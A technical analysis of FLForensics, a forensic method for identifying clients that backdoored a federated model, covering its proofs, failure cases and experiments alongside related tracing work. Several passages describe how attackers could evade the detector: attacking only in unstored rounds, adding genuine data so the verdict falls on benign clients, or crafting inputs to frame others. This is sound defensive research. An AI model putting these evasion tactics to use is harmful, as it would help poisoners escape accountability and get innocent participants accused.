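1. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and does not need to know in advance how many there are. Before measuring distances, the server divides each score by its range across all clients, so that the score with the wider range does not dominate. HDBSCAN may leave some clients outside every cluster, as outliers.
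2. It keeps the clusters whose average target score is positive. These are the candidates, and they may contain malicious or label-rich clients.
3. It adds up the non-target scores of everyone in the candidate clusters and divides by the sum of their target scores. This pooled ratio is the threshold.
4. It accuses every candidate cluster whose own ratio is at or below the threshold.
5. It accuses every outlier whose ratio $s'_i/s_i$ is at or below the threshold.

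Suppose the server has a single check point and a step size of 1, and the model has two parameters. Raising the first parameter by 1 lowers the target loss by 1, and raising the second by 1 lowers the non-target loss by 1. A client's scores are then the same two numbers as its update. The target loss starts at 2.0 and the non-target loss at 1.0.

| Client | Scores $(s, s')$ | Target loss after its update alone | Non-target loss after its update alone | Gap $s'-s$ | Ratio $s'/s$ |
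|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.125 |
| Label-rich benign | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.17 |
| Other benign | (−0.1, 0.2) | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −2 |

HDBSCAN can't form a cluster from one client, so each row here stands for a cluster of, say, ten clients with the same scores. The third cluster has a negative target score, so the server correctly drops it at step 2. This step matters because the cluster's ratio of −2 is the lowest of the three. The pooled ratio of the other two is (0.1 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. The malicious cluster's ratio of 0.125 is below this and the label-rich cluster's 1.17 is above it, so the server correctly accuses the malicious cluster and clears the label-rich one.

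### The definition, the assumptions and the proofs

For every check point $t$, every malicious client $i$ and every benign client $j$, the definition requires that

$$\ell(x,y;w_t+g_t^{(i)}) \le \ell(x,y;w_t+g_t^{(j)}),$$

$$\ell(x',y;w_t+g_t^{(i)}) \ge \ell(x',y;w_t+g_t^{(j)}).$$

In the example, the malicious client's target loss of 1.2 is below 1.4 and 2.1, and its non-target loss of 0.9 is above 0.3 and 0.8, so the definition holds. The definition is hard to satisfy in a real system. With 20 malicious clients, 80 benign ones and 150 check points, 480,000 inequalities must all hold.

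The theory adds two assumptions. Local linearity means that the first-order expansion is exact for both inputs and any client update $\delta$, so $\ell(w_t+\delta) = \ell(w_t) + \nabla\ell(w_t)^\top\delta$. The label-rich assumption is that, at every check point, a label-rich client's update leaves the target loss no higher than any other benign client's update does. Jia and colleagues also assume that all clients take part in every stored round and that $x'$ is a real input with label $y$. They then prove the following.

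- Theorem 1: a malicious client's target score is at least as high as that of any benign client that is not label-rich.
- Theorem 2: a label-rich client's target score is at least as high as that of any other benign client.
- Theorem 3: a malicious client's gap $s'_i - s_i$ is no larger than any benign client's gap $s'_j - s_j$.
- Corollary 1: if $s_i$ and $s_j$ are both positive, then $s'_i/s_i \le s'_j/s_j$.

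The proofs are short. By linearity, each side of the first inequality equals $\ell(x,y;w_t)$ plus a gradient term. Cancelling the common part leaves

$$\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)} \le \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top g_t^{(j)}.$$

Multiplying by $-\alpha_t$ reverses the inequality, and summing over the check points gives $s_i \ge s_j$, which is Theorem 1. The same steps prove Theorem 2 if the label-rich assumption replaces the definition. Applying them to the second inequality gives $s'_i \le s'_j$, and subtracting $s_i \ge s_j$ from this gives Theorem 3.

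To prove the corollary, Jia and colleagues turn the malicious client's ratio into the benign client's in two steps, neither of which should lower it. They first replace the denominator $s_i$ with $s_j$, which is no larger, and then the numerator $s'_i$ with $s'_j$, which is no smaller. But shrinking the denominator lowers a negative fraction, so the first step fails when $s'_i$ is negative. For example, a malicious client with scores (0.8, −0.2) and a benign one with (0.2, −0.1) satisfy both inequalities of the definition, but the malicious client's ratio is −0.25, higher than the benign client's −0.5. The corollary therefore needs the extra condition that $s'_i \ge 0$. Theorem 3 is unaffected because it compares gaps, which are −1.0 and −0.3 in this example, but the algorithm compares ratios.

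### What the definition already contains

When the losses are linear, the first inequality of the definition and Theorem 1 are nearly the same statement. With a single check point they are exactly the same, since the inequality orders the losses and the score is the fall in loss. With many check points, the theorem sums what the definition assumes for each round. The proof therefore gives no new reason to believe that malicious clients have higher target scores than benign ones, since anyone who doubts this will doubt the definition for the same reason.

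The definition implies more than Jia and colleagues need. They state Theorem 1 only for benign clients that aren't label-rich, but the inequality and the proof cover all benign clients. Every malicious client would then have a target score at least as high as the screening centre's, and the server could rank the clients correctly without a non-target input, though it would still need a threshold to separate them. But Jia and colleagues introduce the non-target score because, in their experience, target scores don't distinguish malicious clients from label-rich ones. If the two groups' scores overlap, either the inequality fails somewhere or the overlap comes from curvature in the loss or later processing of the updates.

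The verbal description of the definition is stricter still, and conflicts with the method's purpose. It compares each update with no update, instead of with other clients' updates. Under linearity, every malicious client would then have $s \ge 0$ and $s' \le 0$, and every benign client would have $s \le 0$ and $s' \ge 0$. No label-rich client could have a positive target score, so Corollary 1, which is meant to separate label-rich clients from malicious ones, would never apply. The label-rich client in the worked example has a target score of 0.6, which violates the verbal version but satisfies the inequalities. The inequalities are the better definition, and the proofs use them.

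They are also weak, meaning they allow equality. If all clients send identical updates, every inequality holds with equality, whichever clients are labelled malicious. With 100 such clients, all $2^{100}$ labellings satisfy the definition, and no method could pick out the right one. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the same problem arises without them. If the label-rich client in the example scored (0.6, 0.15) instead of (0.6, 0.7), the three clients' scores would be (0.8, 0.1), (0.6, 0.15) and (−0.1, 0.2). The definition would then be satisfied if only the first client were malicious, and also if the first two were. For any set of updates, it is also satisfied if nobody is malicious, because there is then no pair to compare, so the definition can't establish that an attack took place.

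Weak inequalities also leave no margin for the error that curvature adds to a linear estimate. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so it can't be exactly linear over long distances. For example, if the target loss at some check point is 0.05, no update can lower it by 0.8. If the linear estimate is off by at most $e$ for each update, the proof of Theorem 1 gives only $s_i \ge s_j - 2e\sum_t \alpha_t$, and a malicious client may rank below a benign one. Requiring the malicious client's target loss to be lower by more than $2e$ would preserve the order.

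A margin of this kind makes it possible to bound error rates, which none of these theorems does. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, try to identify clients that fine-tuned a language model on watermarked documents in breach of a licence. Those clients follow the protocol, so this is not poisoning, but the server faces a similar statistical problem. Zhang, Guo and Huang assume that in each round a violator's expected score is at least $m$, that an honest client's lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero, with $\varepsilon < m$, and that the scores vary around these values no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$. The scores from $T$ rounds are summed and divided by $\sqrt{T}$, and a client is accused if the result exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ between $\sqrt{T}\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt{T}m$. The probability of accusing a given honest client is then at most

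$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\gamma-\sqrt{T}\varepsilon)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

and the probability of missing a given violator is at most the same expression with $\sqrt{T}m-\gamma$ in the numerator.

They measured values of about 3.3 for $m$, 1.2 for $\varepsilon$ and 0.85 for $\nu$. With five rounds and a threshold of 4, the bounds come to about 30% for a false accusation and 0.04% for a miss. The first is loose, since the main experiments produced no false accusations. Both bounds shrink exponentially with more rounds if the threshold rises in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Separation is an assumption here as well, but one can measure its size and put it into a bound.

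### When the order is right and the verdict is wrong

The theorems compare clients in pairs, but the algorithm compares clusters with a threshold that depends on which clusters are candidates. In each of the following cases, the scores satisfy the definition and the clusters are equal in size.

| Case | Malicious clusters | Label-rich benign clusters | Threshold | Accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.57 | The malicious cluster |
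| Attackers form two clusters | (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.60 | Only the first malicious cluster |
| Label-rich clients form two clusters | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 1.2) | 0.80 | The malicious cluster and the first benign one |
| Negative non-target scores | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.30 | Only the benign cluster |
| No attackers | None | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.17 | The benign cluster |

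In the second and third cases, the ratios are in the order given by Corollary 1, and a well-chosen threshold would separate the groups perfectly. The pooled ratio fails to separate them because it is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, which can fall among the ratios of either group. Attackers formed more than one cluster in an experiment that Jia and colleagues use to illustrate their method, though the method detected all of them in that case.

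An average also can't be lower than every value that goes into it, so at least one candidate cluster must be at or below the threshold, and the server accuses someone whenever there is a candidate. This is reasonable if the mistake came from an attack, as the method assumes. When that is in doubt, Jia and colleagues suggest first checking the ratio of every candidate cluster. If all the ratios lie between 0.2 and 5, the method can't distinguish target from non-target inputs, and the server should treat the mistake as an ordinary error. This check would prevent the false accusation in the last case of the table, where the ratio is 1.17, but it would not help in the case with negative scores.

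In the published algorithm, the server checks that a cluster's average target score is positive, but it makes no such check for outliers, the clients outside the clusters. If the third client of the worked example, with scores (−0.1, 0.2), were an outlier, the server would accuse it because its ratio of −2 is below 0.57. Yet its update made the attacker's label less likely on the target input and the correct label more likely on the ordinary one, which is how Jia and colleagues describe a benign client. The server would avoid this error if it also required a positive target score before accusing an outlier.

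Which clients become outliers depends partly on how many clients there are. In the experiments, HDBSCAN needs at least seven clients to form a cluster, so three attackers can't form their own. For a dataset with only 40 clients, eight of them malicious, Jia and colleagues entered every client's scores twice to give the algorithm enough points.

With ten clients, clustering can fail altogether. Zhang and colleagues ran the released FLForensics code on their watermarking problem, with three violators among ten clients, and it flagged no one. They attribute this to HDBSCAN. When they replaced it with k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns every point to a cluster, the method caught 33% to 100% of the violators and wrongly flagged 19% to 24% of the honest clients. The low scores with k-means may only mean that the method was built for a different problem, since clients that use watermarked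 text are not attackers. The failure with HDBSCAN is more relevant to a small network of hospitals because it arises in the clustering step, which the theorems leave out.

### Conditions that the experiments change

The theorems require every client to take part in every stored round, but a cross-device server uses only a small sample of clients each round. A client's total score then depends on how many stored rounds it joins. If an attacker scores 0.3 per round in ten stored rounds and a label-rich client scores 0.1 per round in forty, their totals are 3 and 4, so the benign client has the higher total even though the attacker scored higher per round. Attendance distorts the ratio of a client's two scores less than the gap between them, because it affects both scores alike. This may partly explain why the method still worked in experiments where the server picked only 10% of clients per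 round, but Theorem 3, the sound part of the theory, does not cover the ratio.

The requirement that the non-target input $x'$ be real is easier to relax, because the algebra doesn't depend on it. A real input does make the second inequality more plausible, since benign clients train on real examples of label $y$ and can be expected to improve the model's performance on similar ones. They don't train on noise, so whether their updates lower the loss on a random image is an empirical question. Jia and colleagues found that random and real inputs gave similar results in most cases.

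A larger departure is that, in the experiments, Jia and colleagues scale each update to length 1 before computing the scores, so that differences in size between clients and rounds have less effect. The theorems use the original updates, and scaling can reverse the order of the clients' scores. Suppose a malicious update lowers the target loss by 0.8 and has length 4, while a benign one lowers it by 0.6 and has length 1. After scaling, the malicious client's score is 0.2 and the benign client's is still 0.6. The proofs would remain valid if the definition were restated for updates of length 1, but the definition would then describe the scaled updates instead of the ones the clients sent.

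Scaling is useful in practice. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane" to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. The resulting model classified every handwritten zero as an airplane, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. But standard influence estimates did not consistently rank them among the most influential training examples. The model had learned them so well that their losses, and therefore their gradients, were tiny for much of training, which gave them low scores. Correcting for gradient size improved a standard measure of ranking quality by a factor of up to 25.

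Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the same penalty applies to the input whose prediction one wants to explain. FLForensics scales the clients' updates but not the gradient of the target loss. Once the model has fully learned a backdoor, that gradient is close to zero, so later checkpoints add little to any client's score. The evidence against the attackers therefore comes mostly from checkpoints reached while the model was still learning the backdoor.

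Finally, both the definition and the scores ignore any round the server did not store. An attacker who knows that the server stores every tenth round can behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the other nine. The stored updates would then contain no trace of the attack, except by chance. A server could guard against this by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret. Conversely, an attacker who attacks only every fifth round normally falls outside the definition, but can meet it if every stored round happens to be an attack round.

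### What the theorems explain

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that "these assumptions may not hold in practice" and rely on experiments for cases where the assumptions fail. The theory still explains the method's design and helps to show which failures of the assumptions matter.

The definition's ordering of scores needs to hold only for the totals across rounds, so an attacker can have a lower target score than a benign client in some rounds and still have the higher sum. The algorithm also needs less than the definition requires. Candidate clusters must have positive target scores, which removes most benign clients that aren't label-rich, so their non-target scores no longer matter. If the third client in the worked example had scores of (−0.1, −0.2), the second inequality would fail because the malicious client's non-target score of 0.1 is higher than −0.2, but the verdicts would stay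 the same.

This kind of failure may be common. In one attack that Jia and colleagues test, a malicious client copies its own training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them all the target label, so at least half of its examples carry that label. Its update may well improve the model more on ordinary healthy scans than an update from a clinic that has few of them. The definition would then fail, even though the attacker would be no better hidden.

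The result changes if an attacker raises its non-target score above that of label-rich clients. Suppose the malicious clients in the worked example add many genuine healthy scans to their data, and their scores change from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.8, 1.0). Their ratio is now 1.25, the label-rich clients' ratio is still 1.17, and the pooled threshold is 1.7/1.4, or 1.21. The server therefore classifies the attackers as benign and the screening centre as malicious, although the attackers' contribution to the backdoor, as measured by the target score, has not changed. Jia and colleagues argue that an attack outside the definition may also be less effective. The additional scans might weaken the backdoor in a real network, but the theorems don't imply that they would.

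## How the tracing method performs, inside and outside its definition

FLForensics can flag the wrong clients as malicious even when its assumptions hold, so the case for using it depends on experiments. Jia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Sentiment140 (positive and negative tweets) and ImageNet-Fruits (larger photographs of ten kinds of fruit). Each system had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, except the one for ImageNet-Fruits, which had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the server averaged their updates and stored those from every tenth round. For each dataset, tracing started from one misclassified target input picked at random.

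They used three attacks:

- Scaling: a malicious client copies its training examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label and trains on both sets. It can then multiply its update by some factor. The default factor is 1, so in most of these experiments the attackers are data poisoners who follow the algorithm.
- ALIE: the attackers use the same poisoned data but calculate their updates by solving an optimisation problem.
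- Edge: there is no trigger. The attackers add unusual examples with the target label, such as unripe bananas labelled "cucumber", and the target inputs are other examples of the same kind.

The method classified at least 95% of clients correctly in all fifteen combinations of dataset and attack, and made no mistakes in eleven of them.

| Dataset and attack | Malicious clients missed | Benign clients accused |
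|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Edge | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Sentiment140, Scaling | 0 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
| Sentiment140, Edge | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 |
| ImageNet-Fruits, Edge | 1 of 8 | 1 of 32 |

Jia and colleagues give a false positive rate of around 3% for all four cases, but the rate for CIFAR-10 is zero in their detailed figures. On Sentiment140, using a real tweet instead of random words as the non-target input reduced false accusations to one under each attack.

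The non-target score accounts for much of this accuracy. A version that used only the target input also found every attacker on CIFAR-10, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 benign clients under Scaling and ALIE, and 9 under Edge. The simulation assigns ten clients to each label's group, so the 10 flagged under Scaling and ALIE were probably the label-rich clients. FLDetector, which is designed to detect malicious clients during training, did much worse than FLForensics in most of the same tests.

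The method can be useful even when it misses some attackers. Under the Edge attack on CIFAR-10, the model gave the target label to 17.4% of target inputs. Retraining without the accused clients reduced this to 5.6% and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary images, even though two attackers remained.

### Changing the conditions

Jia and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly using the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10. With heterogeneity of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, the method made no mistakes. At 0.7, where about 70% of a client's images belong to one class, it missed 3 of the 20 malicious clients but flagged no benign ones. This may be because some attackers belonged to the group for the target label, so their updates resembled those of label-rich clients. The screening centre, whose scans are nearly all healthy, would have a heterogeneity closer to 1, which Jia and colleagues did not test.

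Increasing the share of attackers made little difference. The method missed 1 of 30 malicious clients when 30% of all clients were malicious and 2 of 40 when 40% were, again without flagging any benign clients.

The method also made no mistakes when the server picked only 10% of clients per round, but in that test the server stored all 1,500 rounds instead of every tenth. The average client therefore appeared in about 150 stored rounds, as many as in the standard setup. At the usual storage rate, it would have appeared in about 15. Storing fewer rounds can lead to errors. When all clients took part but the server kept only ten checkpoints, the method wrongly flagged three benign clients as malicious.

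Multiplying the malicious updates by factors from 0.5 to 40 caused no errors either, partly because the server scales every update to length 1 before calculating the scores. The factor can still affect the scores indirectly by changing the global model.

Under the Scaling attack, the method made no errors with three robust aggregation rules, but it wrongly flagged three benign clients with a fourth, FLAME, which filters out suspicious updates. Jia and colleagues attribute this to FLAME weakening the attack, but that can't be the whole explanation. The attack's success rate was almost the same with FLAME (64.4%) as with FLTrust (64.2%), yet the method flagged no benign clients with FLTrust. Under the Edge attack, it flagged eight benign clients with FLAME and none with FLTrust, although the attack was less successful with FLTrust.

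### Attacks that leave the definition

The loss definition requires malicious clients to behave maliciously at every check point, so Jia and colleagues tested attackers who act only some of the time. They also tested different triggers. The table lists some of these attacks in order of success rate, which is the share of target inputs that receive the target label.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Malicious clients missed | Benign clients accused |
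|---|---|---|---|
| White trigger of 2×2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| Trigger in a random place each time | 10.2% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| White trigger of 3×3 pixels | 14.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack with probability 0.2 per round | 20.0% | 7 of 20 | 1 of 80 |
| Attack with probability 0.5 per round | 54.5% | 2 of 20 | 1 of 80 |
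| Attack with probability 0.8 per round | 61.2% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack in every round | 68.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Attack every fifth round | 73.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

The attacks at regular intervals may still have met the definition, which covers only the rounds the server stored. Jia and colleagues tested intervals of two, five and ten rounds, and the server stored every tenth round. Each interval divides ten, so the attackers attacked in either every stored round or none. The method found all the attackers at each interval, which would be hard to explain if the server had stored only their honest updates. They therefore probably attacked in every stored round. An interval of three or seven would have been a better test of the method outside the definition.

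Attacks at random times test the definition. Each malicious client attacked with probability 0.2 in each round, so it attacked in about 30 of the 150 stored rounds and sent honest updates in the rest. The method missed 35% of these clients.

Jia and colleagues conclude that evading FLForensics makes an attack less effective. Their results support this for the most successful attacks, since the method missed at most one attacker whenever the success rate was above 60%. At lower success rates the relationship is less clear. The method missed seven attackers in the attack with probability 0.2 and none in the attack with the 3×3 trigger, even though the first attack succeeded more often.

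Whether a 20% success rate is low depends on the application. A criminal trying to get a malicious program past a filter can submit several versions, and with five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. However, retraining without the accused clients would leave only seven attackers among 86 clients, or about 8%, which is below the share at which Jia and colleagues consider attacks effective.

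The dilemma appeared in the attacks tested, but no theorem establishes it, because the definition doesn't include the success rate and the theorems don't apply to attacks outside the definition. The attackers changed their timing and triggers, but none tried to raise their non-target score by adding genuine examples of the target label. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, observe that stronger attacks routinely break new defences for deep learning soon after their release, which is a reason to test the method against attackers who know it.

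An earlier experiment shows that an attack can succeed and still be hard to trace, at least with a different tracing method. *Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) simulated attackers who alternate between honest and malicious rounds. In one test on MNIST, three of 100 clients attacked in five rounds, with three honest rounds between attacks, and the backdoor's success rate reached about 94%.

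Their tracing method also starts from one misclassified input with the trigger. The server runs the global model from each round on this input and looks for sudden changes in how closely the output resembles that of the final model. It marks the rounds with these changes as attack rounds and flags clients that took part in several of them as malicious. With three attackers, the method found 63% to 83% of them, depending on the dataset and on whether each attacker used the whole trigger or only part of it. With ten, it found 41% to 54%. The backdoor had a success rate of 98% or more in the models they set out to repair.

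Jia and colleagues did not test this attack, but it would be hard for FLForensics at its default settings. The five attack rounds are four rounds apart, so a server that stores every tenth round would keep at most one of them.

FLForensics scores the change a client makes to the global model, so a client doesn't get a high score merely for inheriting a backdoor. This is an advantage over methods that examine clients' whole models. Zeng and colleagues point out that once the global model contains a backdoor, honest clients start the next round from it, so their local models contain the backdoor too. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with watermarked text, where a simple test of each client wrongly flagged over 57% of the benign ones.

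### Accusations after a failed attack

The attack with the 2×2 trigger had almost no effect on the model, yet the method accused ten benign clients. The server has to accuse someone whenever there is a candidate cluster, because the pooled threshold is a weighted mean of the candidates' ratios and the lowest ratio can't be above the mean. If $S_c$ and $S'_c$ are the sums of the target and non-target scores in cluster $c$, and $r_c = S'_c/S_c$ is its ratio, the threshold is

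$$\theta = \frac{\sum_c S'_c}{\sum_c S_c} = \sum_c \frac{S_c}{\sum_d S_d}\, r_c.$$

Every $S_c$ is positive, because a candidate's average target score is positive, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

By the same argument, the highest ratio is above the mean unless all the ratios are equal. If several candidate clusters have different ratios, the server therefore always clears at least one of them, even if all of them are malicious.

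In the failed attack, the malicious clients had little influence on the target input, so their target scores were probably too low to make them candidates. If the label-rich clients formed the only candidate cluster, its ratio equaled the threshold and the server accused it. This would explain why the server found no attackers and why the number of benign clients it accused matches the size of the group for the target label. A black trigger, which had a success rate of zero, led to exactly the same errors.

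A defender of the method can reply that it is meant for use after a successful attack. With an attack success rate of 0.1%, a triggered image that receives the target label may be an ordinary mistake, and the server should not start tracing from it. The preliminary check of the candidate clusters' ratios is supposed to prevent such tracing. Jia and colleagues tested the check on 50 misclassified target inputs and 50 other misclassified inputs, and it was right for 48 of the target inputs and 49 of the others. They do not report whether it would have prevented the accusations in the failed attacks.

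The check makes the method much safer, but a server that investigates every mistake could still accuse many benign clients. Suppose 1% of the mistakes that users report come from a backdoor. Out of 10,000 reports, the check would correctly pass 96 of the 100 target inputs and wrongly pass 198 of the 9,900 ordinary mistakes. About two thirds of the investigations would start from an ordinary mistake. Each of these would end in an accusation, since an input can pass only if there is at least one candidate cluster. The 2% error rate comes from one error in 50 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

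### Attacks and inputs the method does not cover

FLForensics doesn't work for untargeted attacks. It depends on a difference between the target input and a non-target input, but an untargeted attack damages predictions in general, so a misclassified input is just another non-target input. Jia and colleagues found that the method could not identify the attackers from such an input.

The method worked better against a clean-label attack, in which the attackers alter training images but leave the labels correct. Here they changed pictures of cats so that the model would process them like pictures of dogs. The method found all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged 5 of the 80 benign clients.

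Jia and colleagues leave open what happens if someone crafts the misclassified input to mislead the server. A client receives the global model during training, so it could look for an input that the model misclassifies and for which another client's updates appear responsible, then report that input as evidence of an attack. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about users who report errors to incriminate a data owner. It suggests cryptographic commitments as a safeguard and assumes in its analysis that the reports are honest.

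### Tracing training examples and data owners

Tracing is easier when one party holds all the training data. The method of Shan and colleagues looks for the poisoned examples behind a misclassification by eliminating innocent ones. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then adjusts the model to approximate one trained without a particular group. If the misclassification remains, the method sets the group aside as innocent. It repeats this until it can't remove any more examples. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, over 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

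Jia and colleagues adapted this method to federated learning by giving the server access to the clients' data. They accused a client if the method flagged a larger share of its examples than of all clients' examples. On CIFAR-10, this version found all the attackers but also accused 10 of the 80 benign clients under Scaling and 18 under Edge. Some of these errors may come from the adaptation, because a rule that accuses every client above the average will accuse someone whenever the shares differ.

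They also ran the reverse comparison, using FLForensics to trace individual examples in a centralised dataset. The dataset was unbalanced, and the target label was one of the more common classes. Both methods found nearly all the poisoned examples, but the method of Shan and colleagues wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean ones, compared with 0.8% for FLForensics. Wrongly flagging examples is less serious than wrongly flagging clients, because discarding a fifth of the clean images may reduce accuracy, while flagging an innocent client could mean accusing a hospital of sabotage.

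In *UTrace*, data owners split their data cryptographically among several servers, which train the model together without seeing the data. The owners never calculate updates, so they can only poison data. To trace a misclassification, the servers compare the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the misclassified input at stored checkpoints. An owner's score is the average similarity of its most similar examples (32 in the main image experiments), so a few poisoned examples can stand out in a large dataset.

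Rose and colleagues set the threshold in advance. They train models without any attack, measure the scores that ordinary mistakes produce, and choose a value that only 0.1% of these scores exceed. The system can therefore finish without accusing any client, whereas FLForensics, which uses a pooled threshold, always accuses at least one when there is a candidate cluster.

This caution also makes the method miss more attackers. With ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, *UTrace* identified 95% to 99.8% of the attackers behind a standard backdoor and wrongly accused at most 0.02% of benign owners. Against a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew, it identified a lone attacker half the time and none of the attackers when there were four. Yet the owner with the highest score was always malicious. Always accusing that owner would have caught an attacker every time, but it would also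 have meant accusing someone after every ordinary mistake.

These results don't show how well the fixed threshold would work for label-rich clients, because Rose and colleagues gave all owners nearly the same mix of classes. Their method also assumes that poisoned examples have gradients that align with the misclassified input, and that benign examples do not align enough to cause the error, which is much like the loss definition. They say this assumption held for every attack they tested, but that a poisoner might be able to avoid it by changing how a neural network represents its inputs.

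Apart from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the released FLForensics code, later work has mostly moved to other settings instead of repeating the original experiments. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which studies backdoors in code-completion models, notes that federated tracing methods typically need gradients stored during training, which these models don't retain. Storage could be a serious obstacle for large models. Jia and colleagues needed 15 gigabytes for 150 checkpoints of a small CIFAR-10 network. With the same number of clients and checkpoints, a model with a billion four-byte parameters would need about 60 terabytes.

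*ProToken* (2026) addresses the related problem of determining which clients influenced a particular response from a federated language model. In tests with backdoors in two of six clients, it attributed responses to the right clients with an average accuracy of 98.6%. Because a third of the clients were malicious, these tests provide little evidence about false accusations when attackers are rare.

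## Proofs that assume benign updates lie close together

If benign clients all send nearly the same update, a client that sends a different one stands out. Many proofs in robust learning use this idea, and unlike the loss definition, it doesn't need a misclassified input to start from. How well it identifies malicious clients depends on how much benign updates vary and how far from them an attacker's update must be for the attack to work.

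### The limit on any test

Suppose a benign client's update follows a probability distribution $P$ and a malicious client's follows $Q$. Any test amounts to a set $A$ of updates that lead to an accusation. Its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its false negative rate is $1-Q(A)$, so the two add up to

$$P(A) + 1 - Q(A) = 1 - \big(Q(A)-P(A)\big) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The two sides are equal for the best test, which flags a client as malicious whenever its update is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$.

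In a simple example, each update has a single parameter. Benign updates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious ones follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.38, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.62. If the error rates must be equal, the best rule is to flag every client whose update exceeds 0.5, which wrongly flags 31% of benign clients and misses 31% of malicious ones.

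If the server averages each client's updates over 25 independent rounds, the means are still 1 apart, but the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.2. The distance rises to 0.988, and the minimum sum of the error rates falls to about 0.01, or 0.6% each. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, the server still wrongly accuses about six clients for every one it correctly identifies. Getting both error rates below 0.1% takes 39 rounds, or four times as many if the means are half as far apart.

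The gain from averaging requires noise that is independent from round to round. A client that trains on the same 500 images every time may hold some odd ones by chance, and their effect recurs in every round. If a fifth of the noise variance recurs in this way, the sum of the error rates is at least 0.30 after 25 rounds and cannot fall below 0.26 after any number of rounds. Benign clients must also have the same mean, because averaging does not remove lasting differences between their data.

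The attacker also chooses $Q$. If malicious clients draw their updates from $P$, the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is zero, and no test can do better than accusing clients at random. So a theorem in this setting must either assume a minimum distance between $P$ and $Q$ or guarantee something other than identifying malicious clients.

### Adding up evidence during training

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) takes the second approach. The server tries to minimise a convex loss $f$ over parameters $x$ within a distance $D$ of the starting point $x_1$. In round $t$ it sends the current parameters $x_t$ to all $m$ clients. Each benign client draws a fresh example from a distribution that all benign clients share, and returns the gradient of the loss on that example, which differs from the true gradient $\nabla f(x_t)$ by at most $V$. Fewer than half of the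 clients are Byzantine, and these can return any vector.

Let $g_{t,i}$ be the gradient that client $i$ returns in round $t$. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The server updates two running sums for each client:

$$B_i = \sum_t g_{t,i}, \qquad A_i = \sum_t \langle g_{t,i},\, x_t - x_1\rangle.$$

2. It picks a reference value for each quantity. For $A$, a single number, this is the ordinary median. For $B$, a vector, it is the sum of any client that has more than half of all clients within a distance of $4V\sqrt{TC}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $C$ is a logarithmic factor. The server picks a reference for the latest gradients in the same way, with a distance of $2V$.
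3. It excludes a client for good if its $B_i$ is more than $4V\sqrt{TC}$ from the reference, its $A_i$ more than $4DV\sqrt{TC}$, or its latest gradient more than $4V$.
4. It adds up the gradients of the remaining clients, divides by $m$ and takes a step.

The thresholds come from a concentration bound, which limits how far a sum of random errors can drift. A benign client's errors point in random directions and partly cancel, so after $t$ rounds they add up to something of order $V\sqrt{t}$ and not $Vt$. With high probability, every benign client satisfies

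$$\Big\|B_i - \sum_t \nabla f(x_t)\Big\| \le 2V\sqrt{tC}, \qquad C = \ln\frac{16mT}{\delta},$$

in every round at once, and $A_i$ obeys the same bound multiplied by $D$. The whole guarantee fails with probability at most $\delta$.

With 100 clients, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold for $B$ is about $1{,}840V$. The server excludes a Byzantine client after roughly 1,840 rounds if the client shifts its gradient by $V$ in the same direction every round. If the shift is only $0.1V$ per round, the shifts add up to $1{,}000V$ over the whole run, which is below the threshold, so the server never excludes the client.

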